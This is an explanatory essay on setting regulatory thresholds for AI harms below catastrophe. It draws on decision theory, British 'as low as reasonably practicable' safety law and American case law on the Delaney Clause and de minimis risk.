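# Where to set triggers for regulatory action on AI harms below catastrophe

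## What a regulatory trigger is and which harms lie below catastrophe

A regulatory trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires or allows a regulator or a company to act once it is met. Bank supervision, food recalls and aircraft certification all depend on triggers. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written triggers into rules for "frontier" artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the companies that build those models have included others in their published safety policies. Much of this work concerns catastrophes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

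Many AI harms fall below the threshold for catastrophe, which leaves open how much harm, and how much evidence of it, should oblige a regulator to act. The same problem arose decades earlier in safety, food, chemical and environmental law, where three doctrines developed: reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, ignore it if it is tiny, and act early when the evidence is incomplete.

### The parts of a trigger

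*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Under American bank law, for example, the Federal Reserve supervises a bank more closely if its total assets exceed $250 billion. A complete trigger therefore specifies what someone measures, the value that sets it off, who must then act, and what they must do.

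Drafters can base a trigger on the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to build the model (usually measured in computing power), the model itself (its test results) or its impact (its number of users). Headcount is a poor measure for AI, although many laws exempt small firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a hugely influential model.

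The duty a trigger imposes varies even more. Some triggers only bring a company under a law, while others require a report, require safeguards, or keep a product off the market. The table gives an example of each, drawn from Bommasani and colleagues and from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

| Duty | What someone measures | Threshold | Who must act | What they must do |
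|---|---|---|---|---|
| Come under a law | Computing power used in training | 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) | The model's developer | Test the model, manage its risks, secure it |
| Report | Harm after release | A "serious incident" (EU AI Act) | The same developer | Document the incident and report it |
| Add safeguards | What the model can do | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic's policy, early 2025) | Anthropic | Apply a stricter set of protections |
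| Keep off the market | Lead in a children's product | 100 parts per million (US consumer law) | The manufacturer | Not sell the product |

The same evidence can justify requiring a report but not a ban, because a needless report wastes some staff time while a needless ban removes the whole product. Koessler and colleagues match metrics to duties on roughly this basis. They would use training compute only as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it early but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds, which mark a level of ability in the model, would trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly, would be the best basis in principle. In aviation, for example, the US regulator limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody could estimate AI risk nearly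 that well in 2024, so they recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then deciding mostly on capabilities.

### How to size a risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person comes to harm, and it depends heavily on who that person is. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, illustrates this with hang-gliding. A national average risk of one in twenty million is meaningless because few of the people counted in it hang-glide. A companion chatbot could likewise pose negligible danger on average across a country but serious danger to a small group of isolated teenagers who talk to it every night.

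Societal risk is the frequency of events that harm many people at once. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each neighbour to a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. That individual risk is the same whether ten people live nearby or 100,000, but the worst accident could kill far more people in the larger population. Engineers often plot societal risk on an F/N diagram, which shows the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of deaths (N).

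The Health and Safety Executive also observed that people take many scattered deaths less seriously than a single event that kills the same number. It attributed this partly to the fact that a big accident, unlike accidents to individuals, causes wider disruption and raises questions of public accountability. That is a fair reason to worry more about a reactor than about ladders. But when hundreds of millions of people use a product, the same habit can lead people to overlook a very large total harm.

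Expected harm is the severity of each kind of event multiplied by its probability, summed over all kinds of event. It puts scattered and concentrated losses on one scale. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI misuse. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm the same route would have caused without AI, and add up the differences across routes.

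In a hypothetical example, fraudsters make 1 million scam calls a year, 1% succeed, and each success takes $2,000, for a total of $20 million. Voice-cloning software then raises the number of calls to 3 million and the success rate to 1.5%, which brings the total to $90 million, so AI has added $70 million. If AI also adds a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $5 billion attack on a power grid, that adds $50 million a year in expected harm. Measured by the expected annual harm that AI adds, the scams are the bigger problem, even though no single call is close to a catastrophe.

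That subtraction gives marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what existed before. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models whose weights (inner parameters) anyone can download. They found too little research at the time to determine that risk for cyberattacks or bioweapons. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, for instance by asking whether a model adds danger beyond what search engines already brought. This requires a comparison with what existed before, and most evaluations still lack a systematic one, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

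It also requires a fixed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, every increase looks modest, but the total risk ends up at about 2.6 times its starting level.

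### Harms below the line

Intermediate harm is real harm to people, property or rights that falls below the legal or ordinary meaning of catastrophe, whether it comes from one event or many small ones. Some hypothetical but ordinary cases show how wide the range is. At the low end, a delivery robot knocks over a pensioner, who breaks a hip. A cloned voice persuades a couple to wire away their savings, or a pupil uses an image generator to make fake nudes of thirty classmates. A hiring tool wrongly screens out 5,000 qualified applicants, most of whom never learn why. Harm can also be large in total but barely noticeable to each person, as when a chatbot's bad tax advice costs 10 million users $20 each, or $200 million in all, and hardly anyone complains.

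These harms are also generally better documented. Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific review, listed scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations as having clear and established evidence by mid-2025. They put large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of human control over AI in a second group, with unclear but growing evidence.

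Cybercrime shows how losses can be large in total but still fall below a high threshold. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. These figures cover crime with and without AI, and Anterola and colleagues treat the totals as a minimum because many victims never report. They also note that the property-damage test in SB 53 applies to a single incident, not a yearly total. Losses spread across many small incidents would not meet that test's $1 billion threshold, whatever their total.

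### When to act on uncertain evidence

Suppose a regulator believes that a harm is coming with probability p. If it acts and the harm was never coming, that is a false alarm, which costs F. If it holds off and the harm arrives, that is a miss, which costs M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of holding off is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

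p > F / (F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 9, the regulator should act once the probability passes 10%. If M rises to 99, the threshold falls to 1%. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to check whether AI models act on their stated beliefs. In one case, needless academic support for a student counts as a loss of 100 and a missed dropout as a loss of 1,000, so a college should step in once the probability of dropping out passes 9.1%.

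Medicine had the rule much earlier. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) specifies that the benefit of treating is the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient. For a regulator, M is therefore only the part of the harm that acting would avert, minus the cost of acting. If a safeguard would stop half of a harm of 99, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

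The rule depends on p and the ratio of M to F, so it applies equally to harms below catastrophe. For harms that are already happening, p is close to 1. At 95% certainty, the rule favours acting whenever M is more than a nineteenth of F. It can therefore favour a light safeguard against a modest, well-documented harm as strongly as a burdensome one against a remote disaster.

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and misses. The philosopher Carl Cranor pointed out in *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993) that scientists call a substance toxic only when a false positive is very unlikely, and that this caution lets more real carcinogens through. A regulator who insists on being 95% sure before acting is in effect treating a false alarm as 19 times worse than a miss, a ratio few people would defend openly.

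The rule also assumes that one party bears both F and M. Usually the company and its customers bear the losses from a false alarm, and other people bear the losses from a miss. If F = 1 and M = 9 as before, but the company bears all of F and only a tenth of M, its own best threshold is 1/1.9, or about 53%, compared with 10% for society as a whole. Even an honest and perfectly rational company would therefore wait far too long to act, which is a good argument for having someone else write the trigger.

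Waiting can be the right choice, however, if it allows time to gather evidence. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for doctors, who should leave the patient alone below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and run a test in between. With F = 1 and M = 9, a perfectly accurate study that costs 0.3 is worth doing when p lies between about 3% and 70%, provided the harm does not arrive while the study runs. This wide range suggests that duties to test and report should start well below the point at which a ban makes sense.

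Reversibility also complicates the choice of trigger. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic results from economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, keeping the option to choose differently later has a value of its own. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in 1994 that an irreversible commitment therefore needs stronger justification. Both sides of a regulatory dispute can use this reasoning, one to support acting before a developer publishes model weights it cannot recall, and the other to support waiting before imposing a ban that could bankrupt a start-up and would be hard to undo. A temporary restriction usually leaves more options open than either the release or the ban.

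### Why thresholds are imperfect

Most risk rises smoothly, but a threshold changes the rules at a single point. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations is not noticeably safer than one trained with slightly more, yet only the second automatically falls under the EU's extra duties. Bommasani and colleagues accept this as a drawback of having a workable rule.

A threshold needs a number, so drafters use a proxy they can count, which may not closely track the harm they fear. Training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The number of users tracks actual harm more closely, but nobody knows it until after release, which is too late to impose duties on how the developer trained the model. Someone outside the company must also be able to check the figure. Under an earlier AI rule in New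 York, companies decided for themselves whether it covered them, and many concluded that it did not.

Participants at a meeting described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* pointed out that a number can also reflect a hidden choice of values. Still, there is a strong reason to fix a number early. Koessler and colleagues argue that doing so stops a company from deciding, after it sees the test results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They concede that it also gives the company a motive to produce low estimates. Bommasani and colleagues would choose each measure to suit the rule's purpose, and let regulators adjust the threshold value and replace the measure when it stops working.

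Ziosi and colleagues note that capability tests are a poor guide to one kind of intermediate harm, violations of fundamental rights, because a model's performance alone does not reveal them. A hiring tool can show no dangerous capabilities in any test and still reject applicants because of their age. The evidence of that is in the employer's records.

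## 1949 to 2001: British safety law and risk as low as reasonably practicable

Employers usually know more than anyone else about the dangers in their own workplaces, and British safety law makes them justify any danger they leave in place. They must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. No minimum number of deaths or injuries triggers this duty. An employer has to consider bruised knees as well as explosions, though it can stop spending on preventing minor injuries much sooner. The test comes from a lawsuit over a collapse in a coal mine.

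### The coal mine case

Part of the side of an underground roadway fell on a timberman, a miner who puts up supports, and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that her claim rested on the Coal Mines Act 1911, which required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roadways secure unless they could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable".

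In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held in the Court of Appeal that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave the risk alone only if these were grossly out of proportion to it. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still bases its guidance for inspectors on these two judgments.

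The Board lost, even though the defect in the roadway was hidden. Its officials had never considered whether they could support this road, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from the British legal-advice organisation CASCAIDr. Yet more than half of the existing roads already had supports. The outcome therefore depended less on a calculation of risk against cost than on the Board's failure to consider supports for this road at all.

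The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* extended the test to every employer. Employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and failing to do so is a crime. Section 40 requires the accused to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to put this burden back on the prosecution. UK Parliament records show that the minister Harold Walker refused, because defendants would already have had to work out which precautions were practicable as part of their ordinary duty. That seems right, since a company that has done this work can show it to the court, while a prosecutor would have to reconstruct it from outside.

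In 1993 the Court of Appeal held, in a case against the Science Museum in London, that "risk" in part of the Act means a possibility of danger. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) concluded that the regulator need not wait for anyone to be exposed to a hazard before acting. It leaves out trivial risks and those nobody could reasonably foresee, but makes exceptions for very unlikely events with very large consequences, such as a severe earthquake at a major chemical site.

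When the Act became law, more than 650 people a year died at work in Britain. Elliott and Appleby, writing in the safety trade press, report that the figure later fell below 200. They give the Act much of the credit but say other social and economic trends may have helped. Britain also lost most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry over those decades, so the totals cannot show how many lives the law saved.

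### Three bands of risk

ALARP does not settle whether some risks are too large to run at all. That question became pressing with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could respond. The Health and Safety Executive published these levels in 1988 and revised the document in 1992, after a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a reactor at Hinkley Point. In 2001 it extended the scheme to all the hazards it regulated.

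The scheme has three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if they are ALARP. "Tolerable" means that people put up with a risk for the sake of its benefits and expect someone to keep it under control. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further precautions, but the employer must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

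For workers, the upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. That was roughly the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. For members of the public, the Health and Safety Executive divided the figure by ten, to 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000. The Executive adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations because it thought they could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general.

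The upper boundary of the bottom band is a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, for both workers and the public. That is roughly the risk of a fatal electric shock at home, which does not change how people behave.

These figures mostly describe the risks people in Britain already tolerate, not necessarily those they should. They are also loose, and HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and similar work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. An industry average can hide a very dangerous job, but in practice most risk reduction comes from the ALARP duty rather than the limits.

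The regulator also acted when the average risk was low. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is within the broadly acceptable band. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. This is a useful precedent for intermediate harms that fall mainly on one group.

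HSE, the regulator, added a separate limit for societal risk. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE traced this limit to a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After safety improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk to local people just tolerable.

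The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traced its 2001 limit for a 50-death accident to Canvey, but in 1992 it had described the Canvey limit as 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. Under that version, the tolerable frequency rose tenfold for every tenfold fall in deaths, so a 50-death accident would have been tolerable at up to 1 in 500 a year. The 2001 limit is ten times stricter. Both versions rest on a political judgment about one place, and HSE warned that the limit might not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. American legislators later used 50 deaths to help define an AI catastrophe, but the British figure limits how often such an accident may happen, and employers must still reduce smaller risks.

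All of these limits count deaths. For harmful chemicals, the regulator instead limited how much workers could breathe in. If scientists could find no safe level of a substance and its effects were serious, the regulator normally set a maximum that even the workplaces with the hardest control problems could reasonably meet. Every employer then had to keep exposure as far below the maximum as was reasonably practicable. This system needed measurements of exposure, but not an estimate of how many people would fall ill.

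### How the calculation works

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that could explode. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its lifetime is 1 in 4,000. The table shows how much removing that risk completely would be worth, at 2003 prices.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Total if the plant explodes | Total × 1/4,000 |
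|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| All | 360 | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

A company that weighed costs and benefits equally would spend no more than £9,283. The gross disproportion test multiplies this by a "disproportion factor", and HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case. It might therefore be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. In general, a company may refuse a safeguard that would remove the risk only if:

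C > k × p × M

Here C is the cost of the safeguard, p is the probability of the accident, M is the harm it would cause and k is the disproportion factor. With k = 10, the company must install a £93,000 safeguard if the lifetime chance of an explosion is at least 1 in 4,000. Without the factor, the threshold would be 1 in 400.

The value of preventing a death comes from the government's appraisals of road safety. HSE used a round figure of £1 million in 2001, which means an average person would pay about £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. It doubled the figure for cancer deaths because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. The disproportion factor has a weaker basis, and no court has ever fixed one. The regulator told the Sizewell inquiry that it would use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, and HSE reports that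 its nuclear inspectors start from those figures.

Slight injuries add just £15 to the total because the explosion is so unlikely. But if the plant's everyday work caused 200 slight injuries a year, preventing them over 25 years would be worth £1.5 million, about 160 times as much as preventing the explosion, even with no disproportion factor. ALARP can therefore justify heavy spending to prevent frequent, minor harm that would never come near a threshold for catastrophe.

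### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission objected to letting employers use cost as a defence in this way. A 1989 directive had made them responsible for workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble warned against subordinating safety to "purely economic considerations". The Commission argued that employers were therefore liable for any harm at work unless exceptional or unforeseeable events had caused it. It added that Britain and Ireland had asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause during negotiations over the directive but had not got one. The Commission first complained in 1997 and sued Britain in 2005.

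Britain replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one. British employers faced automatic criminal liability with one narrow defence, and the courts ignored how much a particular employer could afford. Britain also had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in the European Union.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the directive created a general duty of safety but did not require countries to hold employers liable without fault. It also found that the Commission had failed to prove that the British clause fell short of that duty.

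In a press release, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), the regulator, HSE, described the decision as upholding a key element of British law. That was a generous reading, because finding a complaint unproven is weaker than approving the cost test. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained that the judgment was unusually obscure. The court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had also recommended dismissing the case, but McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, pointed out that Mengozzi's opinion left doubts about defences based on more than technical feasibility.

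### Objections to ALARP

The £93,000 ceiling depends on the estimate that the plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. A £200,000 safeguard would cost about 22 times its benefit, so the company seems free to refuse it. But if the true chance of an explosion is three times higher, the ratio drops to about 7 and the company should pay. HSE warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and would not find a refusal convincing on so narrow a margin.

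Even the regulator can overlook how much the proportionality of a safety cost depends on the accident's frequency. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people. If that explosion were as unlikely as the one in the checklist, preventing the deaths would be worth about £50,000, and a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the spending ceiling to only £500,000. Including injuries in the same proportion as the checklist would raise the ceiling to about £700,000, so spending £1 million would still be grossly disproportionate by the regulator's own method.

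There may be no usable estimate of how likely a rare disaster is. The Health and Safety Executive admitted in 1992 that its nuclear inspectors had found only limited use for cost-benefit calculations when judging reactor designs, partly because they could not estimate the odds of rare, severe accidents accurately enough. Operator misjudgments like those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were especially hard to predict because there had been so few of them. Anyone applying ALARP to AI has far less data than those inspectors had.

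The main reply is that most ALARP decisions do not use these sums. HSE expects employers to follow good practice, set out in official codes, guidance and recognised technical standards, "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one, however briefly anyone uses it. A company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid following good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. Similarly, in *Edwards*, the supports in other roads counted against the Board.

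That answer is convincing for familiar hazards, but new ones may have no good practice to follow, and HSE cautions that even a practice used across a whole industry may not be good enough. The regulator then has to rely on further risk assessment, which requires the numbers that are missing.

Regulators can sometimes write the good practice themselves, though, without needing an accident rate. Rules issued in 2000 for work with genetically modified microorganisms listed 14 principles of safe practice and required laboratories to apply them in line with current science. Regulators can also ban a substance without an accident rate if they doubt that any control would work, as Britain did in 1967 with 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily.

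Another objection is that ALARP favours companies, because they hold the cost data and have good reason to exaggerate the cost of a safeguard. HSE tries to limit this with detailed rules. A company cannot use the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do, must subtract any savings, and cannot count postponed production as lost. If its case against a safeguard depends on lost production, it must show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the result. It also cannot use inability to pay as a reason to refuse.

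These rules should catch crudely inflated costs, and a company with no figures loses because it bears the burden of proof. But an inspector still needs to recognise an inflated figure. Even honest figures were hard to produce in reactor design, where the Health and Safety Executive found that neither its assessors nor the designers could readily separate the cost of safety from everything else that shaped a design.

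Operators can also use ALARP to argue for removing safeguards. If the chemical plant already had a system that prevented the explosion, maintaining it at £5,000 a year would cost £125,000 over 25 years. That is above the £93,000 ceiling, so the operator could argue for switching it off. HSE allows companies to relax controls when circumstances change, provided the risk stays ALARP.

A company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards or good practice, or to justify an intolerable risk. When several options are reasonably practicable, it must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is cheaper. These rules give good protection to safeguards that already appear in a code or standard, but much less to those a company added on its own initiative, since the company can say that good practice never required them.

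## 1958 to 1996: American courts and the risk too small to regulate

British employers must keep reducing even small risks while it is cheap to do so. In 1958 the US Congress set a stricter rule for food additives that cause cancer. Under the Delaney Clause, named after Congressman James Delaney, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce ..." in people or animals. The rule applied regardless of dose, cost or benefits. Over the next four decades, federal agencies tried to make exceptions for de minimis risks, which are so small that the law treats them as no risk. Courts allowed such exceptions under several other laws but not under the Delaney Clause.

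### A ban with no minimum dose

In *Les v. Reilly*, Judge Schroeder (1992) traced the clause partly to a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow small amounts of Aramite, a cancer-causing pesticide, in food. Delaney told Congress that the decision had opened a door to carcinogens, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists testified that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, so banning all carcinogens looked like the only safe rule. Congress extended the ban to colour additives in 1960.

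The ban covered more substances as scientists identified more carcinogens. A cosmetics trade association later told a court that scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958, but that by 1978 they knew of 37, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The association's examples from ordinary food included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein.

Chemists were also learning to detect ever smaller traces. One exception to the clause let farmers give livestock a carcinogenic feed additive if approved tests found "no residue" in the resulting food. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* that the FDA could prohibit an additive if no method could reliably measure residues at or above the "no residue" level, so by then the term evidently meant a small amount rather than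 zero.

*Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* concerned a plastic drinks bottle whose walls held traces of acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed laboratory animals. Judge Leventhal (1979) explained that the FDA had at first let up to 300 parts per billion (ppb) of the chemical seep into food, then withdrew its approval for drinks bottles in 1977. Manufacturers developed a new bottle, and tests that could detect 10 ppb found no acrylonitrile seeping from it. The FDA banned that bottle too, because it projected from results for leakier bottles that some acrylonitrile must still seep out. By the time of the ruling, chemists could detect 0.1 ppb.

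Leventhal observed that, by the second law of thermodynamics, a little of any substance passes into whatever it touches. Read literally, the statute would therefore treat all packaging as a food additive and require proof that it was safe. He held that Congress had meant to cover only more than insignificant amounts, and that the FDA could ignore traces too small to raise any safety concern, provided it gave reasons. He sent the case back for the agency to reconsider. Nobody in the case had invoked the Delaney Clause, so the ruling did not address it.

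### What an agency may ignore

In December 1979 the same appeals court set out a general principle in *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had exempted plants emitting less than 50 tons of a pollutant a year from most of a clean-air permit review. It argued that reviewing some 2,400 applications would cost far more than the small cut in pollution was worth. The court replied that an agency can usually waive a rule where applying it would achieve almost nothing, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", but that the agency cannot use this power to give up a real benefit because the cost exceeds it.

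De minimis differs from ALARP, under which a real risk can be accepted because of the cost of reducing it. An American agency that relies on de minimis has to show that the risk itself is trivial.

In July 1980 the Supreme Court went further and required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to show that a risk was not trivial. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. The evidence that benzene caused leukaemia came mostly from much higher exposures, but OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and set the lowest limit it considered feasible. Employers would have had to spend $266 million on equipment and about $200 million on first-year running costs to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

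In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens held that OSHA had to find a "significant" risk at the existing limit before tightening it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a figure in between. Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion containing these examples.

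OSHA had refused to put a number on the risk. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, and Stevens criticised the agency for rejecting this without a proper finding of its own. The estimate works out to 1 in 90,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the risk Stevens himself gave as an example of one worth acting on. Although the witness meant the estimate as an upper limit, OSHA might have had a decent case if it had been willing to calculate the risk.

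Stevens also required OSHA to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". A 50% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed risk, which is hard to believe when the risk is leukaemia. He softened the requirement by letting OSHA make cautious assumptions and act without scientific certainty.

OSHA's benzene rule also set a lower trigger, an "action level" of 0.5 ppm, at which employers had to measure exposure every three months and offer medical examinations twice a year. Nobody challenged this requirement. Stevens suggested that OSHA could use these checks to find out whether it had set the main limit too high, and to remove unusually susceptible workers from exposure before they suffered permanent damage.

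### How to calculate a one-in-a-million dose

Judge Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, described the four usual steps of a risk assessment. Scientists determine whether a substance causes harm, estimate how the risk changes with the dose, estimate how much people take in, and combine the results. For cancer, the simplest version is:

lifetime risk = daily dose × potency

Potency is the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each unit of daily dose. Suppose that rats eat 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight every day, and half of them develop tumours they would not otherwise have had. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the potency is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05. To keep the risk to one in a million, the daily dose must not exceed 0.000001 ÷ 0.05, or 0.00002 milligrams per kilogram. A person who weighs 60 kilograms could take in 1.2 micrograms (millionths of a gram) a day.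 If that person eats and drinks 3 kilograms a day, the diet could contain 0.4 parts per billion of the substance.

The rats in this example received 500,000 times the dose that the calculation permits. Laboratories use high doses because they test too few animals, for too short a time, to observe a one-in-a-million effect directly. The calculation assumes that risk falls in a straight line from those doses down to low ones, but if the body can repair the damage from tiny amounts, the true risk there may be zero. Williams accepted that choosing among such assumptions is always partly a matter of policy.

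To show how small a one-in-a-million lifetime risk is, he cited the danger of eating one peanut containing the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison from mould, every 250 days. Spending about 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington, carries a similar risk. The FDA's figure covers a whole lifetime, but the British "broadly acceptable" band allows a one-in-a-million chance of death every year, which adds up to about 70 times as much risk over 70 years.

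One in a million became a common convention, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the EPA generally used it to define a negligible risk from pesticides. But Travis and Hattemer-Frey (1988), drawing on a review of 132 federal decisions about carcinogens, concluded that regulators often tolerated larger risks.

### Two dyes and four pesticides

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk to people at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA admitted that a literal reading of the Delaney Clause would forbid both, but it claimed an inherent power to ignore trivial risks and proposed one in a million as the general limit. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Cooper,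 the FDA's former chief lawyer, described how the agency had become steadily more confident in such calculations since the early 1970s.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won. Williams agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that this did not matter. Congress had given the FDA discretion over every danger from colour additives except cancer, and had rejected scientists' proposal to exempt minute amounts.

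Williams could see why legislators might have wanted this. They were alarmed about cancer, they thought dyes had little value beyond looking nice, and they could change the law later. If losing a shade of lipstick matters very little, even a small chance of cancer can justify a ban. But he also noticed that the clause could make people less safe. A company barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a 1-in-20-million risk might switch to one that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million.

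The exception would not have saved the FDA any work either, because the agency had needed both the animal tests and a full risk assessment to learn that the dyes were harmless.

The EPA tried the same argument with benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, four pesticides it had found to be carcinogens in 1988. California, several campaign groups and the AFL-CIO trade union federation petitioned the agency to withdraw approvals that broke the Delaney Clause (EPA, 1996). It withdrew some but kept others, arguing that the risk was de minimis.

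The law let farmers leave limited residues of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops, and those residues could carry over into processed food. But if processing concentrated a residue above the limit for the raw crop, as could happen when grapes became raisins, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. The EPA cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that concentration might have little or nothing to do with the risk of cancer, so a more dangerous pesticide could stay on sale because its residue did not concentrate.

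Schroeder ruled against the EPA in July 1992. She wrote that the agency was in effect asking for a "more enlightened system" than the one Congress had created, and that only Congress could provide it. The ruling also affected raw crops, because the EPA's policy was to cancel a pesticide's approval for a raw crop if it could not approve the pesticide for the processed version.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32 pesticides might be banned. Former EPA head William Reilly had warned that growers could replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

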